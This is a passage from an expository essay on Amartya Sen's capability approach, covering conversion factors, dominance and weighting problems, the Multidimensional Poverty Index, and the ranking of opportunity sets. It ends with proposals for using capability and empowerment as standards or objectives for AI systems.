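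But Ann gets no extra income either. Rawls worried that hard cases like hers could distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving them out guarantees the opposite mistake, and that the problem isn't confined to a few hard cases. People's needs differ with their health, climate, work and body size. A large person needs more food and cloth than a small one.

Conversion factors are the things that affect how much a person can do with the same goods. Sen grouped them into four kinds: personal traits, such as being prone to illness; features of the natural environment, such as floods; social conditions, such as crime; and a society's customs. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Appearing in public without shame can therefore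 cost more in a rich country than in a poor one, even though it is the same achievement.

Conversion factors can reverse a comparison of incomes. In one of Sen's examples, two people are poor. One has more money and eats more, but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks the poorer person obviously has the higher standard of living.

### From income to a set of possible lives

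Functionings are Sen's term for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) gave a formal account of how people turn goods into functionings, and *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) sets out that account step by step.

Person *i* starts with a bundle of goods, *xᵢ*. A function *c* lists the characteristics of those goods, such as the protein in a loaf or the route of a bus. These are the same whoever owns the goods. A personal conversion function, *fᵢ*, then turns the characteristics into functionings. It depends on the person's body and surroundings, but also on their choices, since one can eat a loaf or serve it to guests. The result is a list of what the person achieves:

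*bᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*c*(*xᵢ*)).

The person could have bought other goods, or used the same goods differently. If *Xᵢ* contains every bundle they could obtain and *Fᵢ* contains every way they could use one, their capability is the set of all the lists they could have achieved:

*Qᵢ* = {*fᵢ*(*c*(*xᵢ*)) for any *fᵢ* in *Fᵢ* and any *xᵢ* in *Xᵢ*}.

Suppose Ann uses a wheelchair and Ben doesn't, and each has £60 a week for food and travel. Eating well costs each of them £6 a day. Ben can take the bus into town and back for £3, but the local buses have steps, so Ann has to pay £12 for a taxi. The table shows how many days a week each of them can go into town, depending on how many days they eat well.

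| Days of eating well | Ann's trips, at most | Ben's trips, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |

Ann and Ben have the same income, and a bus ticket has the same characteristics for both. But Ben's conversion function turns the ticket into a trip, and Ann's does not. To achieve any combination in her column, Ann must give up food for travel or travel for food, while Ben can have close to the maximum of both.

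Ann would need £120 a week to be able to do everything Ben can, which would pay for six days of eating well and seven taxi rides. The bus company could achieve the same by switching to buses with ramps, without changing anyone's income. Comparing incomes would not show that anything needed fixing, and comparing satisfaction would show it only if Ann minded.

### Fasting and starving

Suppose Ann and Ben both eat well every day and go into town once a week. Ann can't go more often without eating less, while Ben could go six times but likes staying at home. Their functionings are the same, so we can see the difference between them only by looking at what else they could have done.

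Sen gives the example of two people who are equally undernourished. One has no money for food, and the other could eat but is fasting for religious reasons. One way to record this difference is to describe functionings more fully, so that fasting means going without food when one could eat, which the person with no money can't do.

The argument is less clear when a person loses options they would never have taken. If someone chooses one way of life out of four and the other three then become unavailable, their daily life stays the same. Sen thinks it is reasonable to see some loss even here, but he gives most weight to the life a person actually leads. He also does not measure freedom by counting options. If *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, a choice between *x* and *z* is better than a choice between *y* and *z*, even though each offers two options.

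Basu and López-Calva would ideally record both a person's capability set and what the person chose from it. They point out that we learn little from the fact that someone stayed in Poland and didn't visit Florida until we know whether that person could afford the trip and get a visa.

### Ranking people by what they achieve

Ann's capability set lies inside Ben's, so we can tell that she has less capability without deciding how much a trip is worth in food. Real cases are harder, partly because researchers can rarely observe the lives people could have led. Instead, they mostly compare achievements, which they can check.

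Sen compared China and India in this way in 1985. According to World Bank figures, China's income per person had grown by 5.0 per cent a year from 1960 to 1982 and India's by 1.3 per cent, which left China 19 per cent ahead. For those figures to be right, China's income per person in 1960 must have been little more than half of India's, but other estimates from around that time put the two countries close together or China ahead. The figures on how people lived were clearer. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two thirds of the Chinese could read, compared with about a third of Indians.

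Achievements can also reveal inequality within a family. Household income doesn't show who gets the food, but doctors can weigh and measure the children. Sen cites evidence that girls in rural India were more undernourished than boys in the same village, and sometimes than boys in the same family.

If one person does better than another in some respects and no worse in the rest, we can rank the two without deciding how much each respect matters. Sen calls this dominance. It works well for comparing the very rich with the very poor, because the rich often do better in every respect. It doesn't rank China above India, because China had a major famine between 1959 and 1961 and gave its citizens less access to news.

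We can rank more pairs of people by agreeing on a rough range of weights. Suppose Cara eats well every day and gets out once a week, while Dev eats well on four days and gets out three times. Cara has three more days of good food and Dev has two more trips, so Cara is ahead if a day of good food is worth more than two thirds of a trip. If everyone whose view we consider reasonable thinks it is worth at least one trip, they can disagree about the exact figure and still agree that Cara is ahead. If some of them think it is worth only half a trip, the comparison stays open. Sen accepts such gaps in the ranking.

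If we allowed every possible weighting, only dominance would remain, so we still need some way to decide which weights are reasonable.

### Who chooses the list and the weights?

Sen says the weights can come from either the person's own judgement of what matters in their life or standards widely shared in their society. The choice depends on the question. The person's own judgement is suitable for finding out whether they think they live better than their neighbour, while shared standards are suitable for measuring poverty.

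Sen's example of shared standards is *Poor Britain* (1985), for which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley surveyed people about what everyone needs. The answers were fairly uniform, and by those standards about a seventh of the population, including two and a half million children, lacked the minimum. Researchers can establish that people hold these opinions, but this doesn't show that the opinions are right.

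Utilitarians often object that it is paternalistic to override people's own utility. Sen replies that judging something valuable is different from wanting or enjoying it. Ann could say that she values going out but has learned to be happy at home. If we count her lack of transport as a disadvantage, we are agreeing with her judgement, even though she would say in a survey that she is satisfied. The objection would be fair if she had thought about it and decided that going out was worthless.

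Sen has declined to draw up a single list of capabilities for all purposes, because he thinks people should decide what to include through public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice needs a definite list, and proposes ten central capabilities. They include a life of normal length, bodily health, safety from violence, education and imagination, friendship, play and political participation. In her view, governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each of them, and plenty of one can't make up for too little of another.

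Thresholds make some comparisons easy. If Ann is below the threshold for getting around safely and Ben is above every threshold, Ann has a claim on the government that Ben lacks. If Ben is instead below a different threshold, both have claims, and the list alone doesn't determine whose comes first when there isn't money for both. Someone also has to decide how high to set each threshold.

We can test lists of capabilities by asking people what they value. In fieldwork he calls "empirical philosophy", Clark found that most people would probably endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum name, but that their accounts leave out many things people have reason to value. This is better support for a short list of basic capabilities than for a list that claims to include everything that makes a life go well.

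### Scoring a household for poverty

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index combines a list, thresholds and exact weights. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), which bases its counting method on Sen's approach. The index covers health, education and standard of living, each making up a third of the score. The table summarises the indicators and weights in UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) and applies them to an imaginary family of four.

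| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | This family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | An adult under 70 or a child is undernourished | 1/6 | Deprived (the daughter) |
| Child mortality | A child in the family has died in the past five years | 1/6 | Not deprived |
| Years of schooling | Nobody old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 | Not deprived |
| School attendance | A child of school age isn't attending, up to class eight | 1/6 | Not deprived |
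| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Deprived (charcoal) |
| Sanitation | Its toilet is inadequate or shared with other households | 1/18 | Deprived (shared) |
| Drinking water | It has no safe water within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 | Deprived (40 minutes) |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Not deprived |
| Housing | The floor, walls or roof are inadequate | 1/18 | Not deprived |
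| Assets | It owns very few goods such as a phone or bicycle | 1/18 | Not deprived |

The family's score is 1/6 + 3/18, which is 1/3. PWOnlyIAS's study guide *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* explains that people count as poor if they are deprived in at least a third of the weighted indicators, so this family is just poor enough to count. A neighbouring family with the same four deprivations and no electricity is worse off under any positive weights. If the first family switches from charcoal to gas, its score falls to 5/18 and it no longer counts as poor, although the daughter is as undernourished as before.

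The index counts poor people, but it gives everyone in a household the same score. A well-fed boy gets the same score as his underfed sister, so the index can't reveal the inequality between girls and boys that Sen found by looking at individual children. It also mostly measures achievements rather than capability. Someone who is undernourished because of a fast would count the same as someone who can't afford food. This matters little for a measure of severe poverty, since few families choose to walk 40 minutes for water, but it would matter more in a rich country.

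In October 2026, UNDP reported that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, were poor by this measure. In sub-Saharan Africa the share was 51.4 per cent. According to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), the total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first increase since the index began. The update includes new surveys from 13 countries, so part of the increase may reflect newer data.

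A country's overall value is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. If 20 per cent of people are poor and their average score is 1/2, the value is 0.1. The value therefore falls if poor families get electricity, even if they remain poor. Of the 89 countries with data over time, 33 have halved their value in under 15 years.

### What remains of Robbins's objection

Sen points out that Robbins's objection, even if it were sound, applies only to comparisons of mental states. People who disagree about whether a girl is undernourished, or how far she walks for water, can settle the question by measuring. A blood test, which Robbins dismissed as a way to compare mental states, can show whether a child is anaemic.

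Someone who thinks that welfare is pleasure could object that Sen is comparing something other than welfare. Knowing that Ann gets out less than Ben doesn't tell us which of them feels better, and the capability approach offers no new way to find out. Sen's answer is the argument from adaptation, that we care about Ann's situation even when she feels fine. Accepting that argument gives people a reason to compare capabilities, but those who reject it still face Robbins's original problem.

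Part of Robbins's objection remains even for those who accept this approach. The index gives a child's death the same weight as a child's absence from school, and no household survey could show whether that is correct. Sen accepts this, and writes that even choosing which functionings to count "is itself a valuational exercise". He had already said in *Equality of What?* that the weights would depend on a society's culture and conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* accordingly says the approach provides "part of what is needed" to compare people's well-being.

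The index's published weights come close to the openly stated ethical assumptions that Robbins asked economists for, and they apply to everyone. If the office assistant used weights like these, it would no longer need the factor for converting Ben's utility into Ann's. It would still need a weight for a chance of a job relative to a morning with the newspaper, regardless of who has the interview.

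## Where do capability comparisons fail?

Suppose Ann scores 8 out of 10 for health and 3 for education, while Ben scores 3 for health and 8 for education. Each leads in one respect, so we can't rank them by dominance. If health makes up 60 per cent of an overall score and education the rest, Ann leads by 6 to 5, but if health makes up 40 per cent, Ben leads by the same margin. Economists call the choice of weights the indexing problem.

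Kenneth Arrow raised this problem in 1973 as an objection to Rawls, whose primary goods also come in several kinds. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) quotes Arrow's claim that weighing the goods against each other is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". Rawls thought it was less difficult, because his theory gives priority to the least advantaged group and so needs exact weights only for that group, as long as we can be sure that everybody else is better off. He thought we often could be, since better-off people frequently have more of every good that varies.

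How often dominance can rank two people depends on how many dimensions we compare. Suppose that people's scores in different dimensions are independent and that nobody ties. Ann has a 1/2 chance of leading Ben in any one dimension, so with two dimensions she leads in both with a probability of 1/4. Ben has the same chance, so dominance ranks half of all pairs. With *k* dimensions it ranks a share of 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is 1/16 with five dimensions and 1/512 with the ten on Nussbaum's list. The share is higher if people who do well in one dimension also tend to do well in others. Still, a longer list leaves more pairs unranked, although it covers more of what matters.

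### Ann's values, Ben's values and dominance

Capability comparisons can conflict with people's preferences or values even when they rely on dominance, which requires no agreement on weights because it assumes only that more of everything is better. Sen extended this idea to a range of reasonable weights and called it the intersection approach. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, proved that this approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everybody has the same preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a similar conflict between dominance and even minimal respect for differences in what people or their communities value.

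Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, give a short proof. In slightly simplified form, the conflict is between four conditions:

- **Dominance.** Someone with more of every functioning is better off than someone with less, whoever the two people are.
- **Respect for valuations.** One person can be better off with combination *x* than with *y*, while another is better off with *y* than with *x*, because they value different things.
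- **Continuity.** If a person is better off with one combination than with another, a small enough change to either doesn't reverse this.
- **Consistency.** The ranking never goes in a circle.

Suppose Ann gives health a weight of three quarters and education one quarter, and Ben does the opposite.

| Who is better off | Why |
|---|---|
| Ann with health 8 and education 3, compared with Ann with 4 and 9 | Her own weights (6.75 against 5.25) |
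| Ann with 4 and 9, compared with Ben with 3 and 8 | Dominance |
| Ben with 3 and 8, compared with Ben with 9 and 4 | His own weights (6.75 against 5.25) |
| Ben with 9 and 4, compared with Ann with 8 and 3 | Dominance |

The last row leads back to the first, so the ranking is circular. Olga and Neil's careers produced a similar circle, but this one doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. A smaller disagreement would also produce a circle. If Ann prefers *x* to *y* even slightly and Ben prefers *y* to *x*, we can add a tiny amount of health and education to *y* for Ann and to *x* for Ben. By continuity, each still prefers the other combination, and the additions are enough for dominance to apply.

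A planner who compared only functionings could therefore make everybody worse off by their own standards. Suppose one plan gives Ann 8 and Ben 3 on a first functioning, and Ann 3 and Ben 8 on a second. Another plan gives Ann 4 and Ben 9 on the first, and Ann 9 and Ben 4 on the second. The second plan seems better to the planner, because Ben does better on both functionings than Ann did under the first plan, and Ann does better on both than Ben did. But Ann and Ben both prefer the first plan, because Ann cares more about the first functioning and Ben cares more about the second.

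The same conflict can arise within one person's choices. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) discusses an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a car buyer always prefers a car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When the two qualities conflict, the buyer gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes and to style when comparing two Bentleys. These preferences can't be both consistent and continuous. So the conflict comes from applying dominance across contexts while letting the weights vary with the context, which in comparisons between people is the person whose life is being assessed.

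Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that dominance is the condition to give up. In their example, one person has 100 oranges and one apple but cares almost exclusively about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost exclusively about oranges. The first has more of both fruits, yet it seems odd to call that person better off. The example is less persuasive for health and education, since hardly anybody is indifferent to either, but the proof only requires that people have different priorities.

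### One list, fewer comparisons or a reference point

The simplest way to avoid the circle is to use the same weights for everyone, as the global poverty index does. Dominance then holds in every case, but Ann's own priorities no longer affect how well off she is. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who keeps dominance for all combinations, and doesn't let tiny changes cause jumps in the ranking, must count two people with the same functionings as equally well off, whatever they value. Rawls suggested taking the weights from a representative member of the least advantaged group, but a member with unusual priorities could object to being judged by someone else's idea of a good life. This objection is weaker for severe poverty, where people mostly agree on what is urgent, than for comparing an academic with a banker.

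We could instead respect everybody's own weights and compare fewer people. Tungodden and Vallentyne propose comparing people whose values have the same structure, even if different things play the same role for each. If Ann counts health three times as much as education and Ben does the reverse, Ann with 8 in health and 3 in education is as well off as Ben with 3 in health and 8 in education. This treats their two ideas of a good life equally. But if Ben counted education only twice as much as health, the method would not compare them. Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that few people may match closely enough for it to apply.

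Fleurbaey's equivalence approach compares far more people. It starts with a line of reference combinations, such as those where health and education have equal scores. For each person, we find the point on the line that they consider exactly as good as their actual situation, then compare those points. Ann considers health and education scores of 8 and 3 as good as 6.75 for both. Ben considers 9 and 4 only as good as 5.25 for both. So Ann is better off even though Ben has more of both, because he has little of what he cares about most. Dominance still holds along the line, so anybody with 6 and 6 is better off than anybody with 5 and 5.

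The approach has an important advantage over adding up utilities. It uses only how each person ranks combinations, so doubling Ben's utility numbers doesn't change the result, and we don't have to know whether he feels things more intensely than Ann does. But the result does depend on the reference line we choose. If the health score is always twice the education score on that line, Ben comes out ahead.

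| Reference line | As good as Ann's 8 and 3, to her | As good as Ben's 9 and 4, to him | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 6.75 and 6.75 | 5.25 and 5.25 | Ann |
| Twice as much health as education | 7.7 and 3.9 | 8.4 and 4.2 | Ben |

Fleurbaey treats who should pick the reference as a question of fairness. If people have a right to an equal share of some resources, it is natural to ask whether each person considers their situation better or worse than that share. Someone who would rather have the equal share has a complaint that someone who prefers their actual situation doesn't have. This works well for land or money, but it is less clear what an equal share of health would be.

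Economists often compare people by equivalent income, the income that would make a person's life exactly as good for them as it is now if everything else were at a reference level. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, use perfect health and perfect social relations as the reference, and acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same illness and each earn £2,000 a month. Ann would give up half her income to be healthy, and Ben would give up a tenth. Their equivalent incomes are £1,000 and £1,800, so Ann is worse off. If the reference were the illness they already have, both would have equivalent incomes of £2,000 and count as equally well off.

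Ben may value health less because he has other priorities, or because he has been ill for so long that he no longer hopes to recover. In the second case, the equivalence approach has the same flaw that Sen found in comparing people by how well their desires are satisfied. Using people's own preferences, even without utility numbers, means accepting whatever has shaped those preferences. We could instead use the preferences people would have on reflection, but someone would then have to decide what those were.

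If people's values are similar, dominance is still a good rough guide. Suppose Ann gives health a weight of 55 per cent and Ben gives it 45 per cent. Whoever leads by more than 1 point in both health and education also comes out ahead on the line of equal scores. If the weights are 75 and 25 per cent, the lead has to be more than 5 points. The conflict therefore makes small leads unreliable when people disagree a lot about what matters, but it gives no reason to doubt that a healthy graduate is better off than a sick child who has never been to school.

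### Twenty flavours of crisps

Comparing two people's capabilities means comparing sets of possible lives, which can still conflict with people's own values. Fleurbaey shows that the same circle can arise between sets, because people can disagree about which set is better. Comparing sets also raises a new question about how much the options a person doesn't choose are worth.

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three conditions for ranking sets of options by freedom of choice. First, all sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice. Second, two options offer more freedom than either alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. The paper proves that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to count the options.

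The proof starts with sets that offer no choice because they contain only one option. Having only a bus offers as much freedom as having only a taxi, so the two sets must still offer equal freedom if we add a train to both. Repeating this with other options shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Since an extra option always adds freedom, the larger of two sets always offers more.

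Suppose Ann has twenty flavours of crisps and one job to choose from, while Ben has one flavour and three jobs. Ann has twenty possible combinations and Ben has three, so counting gives Ann much more freedom. Dividing the flavours more finely would increase her lead. Hausman rejected counting the options below a person's position in their ranking because that count also depends on how finely the options are divided. An AI system that maximises the number of goals a person can reach has the same problem.

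Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered the rule naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the condition that any two sets with one option each are equal. If we keep that condition but weaken the other two, we still have to count options, though options beyond some number may add nothing. So if we treat a good job and a bad one as equal when each is the only option, we have to ignore quality in larger sets too.

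Economists more often value a set by its best option. This is sensible for someone whose preferences we know, but it gives the other options no value. Jill, a graduate in Foster's paper, wants to be a civil engineer. Under this rule, she is equally well off whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many. If we value capability sets this way, we are back to comparing what people achieve, at least when they choose what they most prefer.

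Foster also describes a rule for cases where people's preferences may change or aren't fully known. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. If Jill might end up preferring teaching, a set with both careers therefore offers more than either alone. The rule also explains why twenty flavours of crisps matter less than three jobs, provided that we rule out strange preferences. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, defends a related condition, that a new option doesn't add to the value of a choice if any rational person would like it less than the options already available.

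How Foster's rule ranks sets of options depends on which preferences we consider possible. If only one is possible, the rule compares sets only by their best option. If every preference is possible, it can rank two sets only when one contains all the options in the other. Between these extremes, someone has to decide what Jill might reasonably want, which is as hard as deciding on a list of capabilities.

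Many people seem to count options when they judge freedom. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare insurance plans that offered different hospitals. A large majority judged freedom mainly by the number of hospitals on the menu, but when asked which plan was better overall, more of them judged by the quality of the hospitals. Even so, over 80 per cent at least once preferred a plan with more freedom although its best hospital was no better, and they did so in 48 per cent of the cases where this was possible. These people evidently valued choice for its own sake, but they didn't equate more freedom with being better off. The menus had at most three hospitals, so we can't infer from the survey how people would weigh a trivial choice against an important one.

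### Options nobody took

Even a perfect rule for valuing capability sets would be hard to use, because we observe only the life a person leads, not the others they could have led. If Jill becomes a teacher, she may have preferred teaching, or her society may have barred women from engineering, and we can't tell which from her job alone. To find out whether she could have become an engineer, we need evidence about laws, prices, employers and family pressure.

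Comparing Jill with similar people helps only if we know that they want similar things. If 5 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men in her town become engineers, women may have fewer options or different preferences. They may also prefer teaching because they grew up knowing that nobody would hire them as engineers.

We can sometimes learn more about what people are able to do by changing their options. If the town's buses get ramps and wheelchair users start making more trips, the old buses were probably limiting their travel. But if the number of trips doesn't change, we can't conclude that they could already travel freely, because they may still be unable to reach the bus stops, or may need time to find new reasons to go out. We can also ask people what they could do, although someone who has never tried to get a job may not know whether anybody would hire them.

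A person's options also depend on other people's choices. Suppose ten employees may each book the only quiet room this morning. Each can use it if the other nine don't, so we could credit all ten with the option, though only one can take it. If we count only the options people have whatever others do, none of the ten has it. If we take the others' bookings as given, Ann's capability shrinks when Ben books the room, even though nothing about her has changed.

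The right definition depends on the purpose. A planner who wants to know whether the office has enough rooms needs to look at which combinations of options people can use at the same time. To check whether the booking rules discriminate against Ann, the planner would do better to ask what she could do if she booked first. Adding up individual capability sets would be a mistake in either case, because it would count one room shared by ten employees as ten rooms, and adding an eleventh employee would raise the count to eleven.

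### Whose list, and who pays for expensive tastes?

The economist Robert Sugden questioned in 1993 whether anyone could apply Sen's framework, given how many functionings might matter and how much reasonable people disagree about a good life. He later objected, more basically, to Sen's idea of what people have "reason to value", arguing that if public discussion decides what counts as a reason, the majority can disregard something a person actually wants. Sugden would rather give people more opportunity to satisfy whatever desires they turn out to have.

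Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should guarantee capabilities and usually leave people to decide whether to use them. Someone with enough food can still fast, and someone with the right to vote can stay at home. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks different purposes need different lists. She wants researchers to write down their lists, explain how they chose them, and include everything important before they consider what they can measure. These steps make a list easier to challenge but don't guarantee that everybody will accept it.

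Offering people an option without forcing them to use it only partly answers the charge of paternalism, because options cost money. If a council spends £1 million on a theatre because culture is on its list, residents who would have preferred a football pitch can stay away, but they still don't get a pitch. The council has replaced their weights with its own. It has to justify doing so, and it may have good reasons, for instance if the residents never had a chance to discover theatre.

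Other objections concern what people can fairly demand from each other. Suppose two people each need an extra £30 a day to be content with their meals, one because an illness requires a special diet and the other because he deliberately developed a taste for expensive food. Only the first has a claim if the relevant capability is being well nourished, but both do if it is being content. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 2000 that Sen's approach therefore isn't a separate theory. In his view, equalising capabilities amounts to equalising welfare if they include happiness and self-respect, and to equalising resources if they don't, with health and physical abilities counted as resources.

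Sen's defenders can accept that the two theories often recommend the same thing and still think that capability explains why. A wheelchair matters because of what its user can do with it. But Dworkin's objection shows that the choice of which functionings to list determines who has to pay for an expensive taste. The philosopher Richard Arneson held that what matters is whether people could have avoided the taste. Under his proposal of equal opportunity for welfare, someone who, through no fault of their own, can enjoy only expensive music could have a claim to help. A list of basic functionings gives that person no such claim, whether or not the taste was avoidable.

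Talent raises a similar problem. Suppose Cara could learn to play the violin well with £100 of lessons, while Dev would need £20,000 of lessons and might still play badly. Trying to equalise their capability to play well would mean spending nearly all the money on Dev. Nussbaum's thresholds avoid this, since nobody needs to play the violin well to have a decent life. Dworkin's own solution was to ask what insurance people would buy if they all faced the same risk of disability or lack of talent. Most would probably insure against being unable to walk, and few against being bad at the violin. This sets compensation without comparing anyone's satisfaction, but somebody has to guess what people would buy. A person with unusual needs also gets only the cover that others would have wanted.

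Arneson also argued in 1990 that weighting capabilities to form an index brings utility back. If the weights are the same for everybody, they impose one idea of a good life. If they follow each person's preferences, the index seems to measure how well those preferences are satisfied, which Rawls and Sen wanted to avoid. Fleurbaey shows that this dilemma is unavoidable only if we must compare two people's situations using nothing but the utility each gets from their own situation. The equivalence approach also uses how each person ranks their situation against a reference, so it can respect preferences without comparing levels of utility. This answers the logical part of Arneson's argument, but it won't satisfy someone who rejects utility because people adapt to hardship, since their preferences may have adapted too.

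### When a system has to choose

Sen accepted gaps in the ranking because the clear cases are often enough to act on. We don't have to know whether an academic is better off than a banker to decide that food should go to someone who is starving. This is a good defence when we are looking for serious injustices, because a government can deal with the clear cases first and keep debating the others.

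At nine o'clock, the office assistant has to give the room to Ann, give it to Ben, or leave it empty, which helps neither of them. A system that distributes clinic appointments or grants also has to decide about people it can't rank, and an incomplete ranking doesn't determine how it should decide.

Burone and Decancq's study shows how much can depend on those cases. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with a life of perfect health and perfect social relations but a lower income. In the first question, the lower income was half the person's own, and each answer narrowed the range for the next question, for up to ten rounds. The questions ended if the person answered "Don't know", as 26 per cent did. Someone who earns €1,800 might prefer the healthy life with €900 but be unable to decide at €450. We then know only that their equivalent income is somewhere between 0 and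 €900.

Sen's defence seems to succeed only in part. About 88 per cent of pairs had ranges that didn't overlap and could be ranked, but the remaining pairs make a large difference to who is in the worst-off tenth.

| Measure used to find the worst-off tenth | Average monthly income | Answered "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of each person's range | €1,606 | 65% |
| Middle of the range | €1,111 | 32% |
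| Top of the range | €1,075 | 20% |

Fewer than half of the people who are in the worst-off tenth when ranked by the bottom of their range are also in it when ranked by the top. In practice, ranking by the bottom gives priority to people who found the question hard, and whose average income is not far below the €1,798 of the whole sample. The argument for using the bottom is caution, since it protects anybody who might be badly off. Burone and Decancq prove that, under four fairly natural conditions, a complete ranking must score everyone by a weighted average of the two ends of their range, but the conditions don't determine the weight. The test was also favourable to Sen because everyone faced the same reference life, and disagreement about the reference would leave more pairs unranked.

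A designer could have the system toss a coin in unranked cases. But if it ranked people by dominance alone, Ann could be 7 points behind Ben in health and 0.1 ahead in education and still have only an even chance of getting help. Narrowing the range of acceptable weights would fix this case, but in cases near the edge of the range, who gets help would still depend on where someone chose to set that edge.

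When a system chooses freely between plans it can't rank, a series of choices can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a system that manages Ann's support starts with a plan that gives her 8 for health and 3 for education. It can't rank this plan against one with 3 and 8, so it switches. Later it can't rank 3 and 8 against 7 and 2, so it switches again. Ann now has less of both than she started with, although the system never switched to a plan it ranked below the one it replaced. The system can avoid this by keeping a record of the plans it gave up and rejecting any plan worse than one of them. But if it manages support for thousands of people in separate departments, each department would have to know which plans the others had given up.

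The system could also refer unranked cases to officials. If it relied on dominance alone across five independent dimensions, it would refer fifteen out of sixteen comparisons. The officials would also need to weight the dimensions, and unless they agreed on the weights, the outcome for Ann could depend on which official read her file.

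## Can an AI system be given human capability as its objective?

Designers can use capability to evaluate a system themselves, much as UNDP's researchers assess households for poverty, or they can turn it into a number for the system to maximise. Evaluators can leave hard comparisons open, as Sen did, but a system that maximises a number needs a score for every option, including options that help one person at another's expense.

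### A standard for designers

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) ask when an AI system benefits someone. They start from Sen's capability set and add the person's social conditions, such as whether a library is nearby and whether custom allows the person to go there. An AI system can change people's resources, skills or social conditions, so it can expand or reduce what they are able to do.

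They set two conditions for a permissible system. First, if a person could already reach a minimum level of each basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list, the system must leave them able to do so. Second, for each life the person considers best, the system must leave them an option at least as good in every respect they care about. These judgments depend on the person's considered values, which can differ from what they want at the moment. For example, someone who expects to get drunk may install software that stops them sending emails they would regret.

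London and Heidari also distinguish trivial from meaningful benefits. A voice-controlled speaker adds an option, but for most people it is a small convenience. A meal planner that lets an older person with a failing memory shop, cook and keep living alone protects something important. A monitoring device that children install for a parent's safety may instead undermine something important, if the parent values privacy more than safety.

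This model compares each person with a minimum, and compares their options before and after. The minimum doesn't depend on wealth or on the society someone lives in, though it allows for severe disability. We can therefore use the model to say that Ann is below the minimum and Ben is above it, but not to say whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss. London and Heidari leave the question of whose interests come first to a theory of justice.

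In the quiet room case, the model can help if Ann's interview is part of her chosen career and reading the newspaper is only a habit for Ben, because giving Ann the room then takes nothing important from him. But if both have interviews, and either could have used the room before the assistant stepped in, every choice takes a valued option from somebody, even leaving the room empty. No choice is then permissible under the model. That would be a serious fault in an objective, but London and Heidari say they want the model to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary and don't intend anyone to automate it.

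In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose an audit for medical AI. Auditors ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from a tool, and how its developers have allowed for them. One of their examples is a widely used health-risk algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm estimated need from health care spending, which works only for people who can get care.

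In another example, a company uses an AI tool to choose which diabetes patients will receive free healthy meals. The developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that relate to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and discuss changes with the developers. The reviewers might find that the programme assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave, or that the developers left out poorly scanned medical records, which may come from areas with worse services.

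Such an audit can show that the same tool gives two people different opportunities, but not who should get the meals if there are only enough for half the patients. Ratti and Graves suggest that a minimum, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could narrow the choice, but they leave the remaining trade-offs to discussion. Bondi, Xu and colleagues had already proposed in *Envisioning Communities* (2021) that the community a system affects should decide which capabilities matter. They reject adding up benefits because the total can favour majorities, and they acknowledge that community members may disagree.

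### Empowerment as channel capacity

The best-known measure for an objective of this kind involves no list of capabilities. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and what happens next. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a channel can carry. Here the agent sends information by acting, and the resulting state of the world is the message received:

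empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

*I*(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information between the action *A* and the resulting state *S*′, which measures how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Someone who can open any of four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because 2² is 4. If two of the doors lead to the same room, this drops to 1.58 bits. A light switch that always works gives 1 bit, and one that does the opposite one time in ten gives 0.53 bits.

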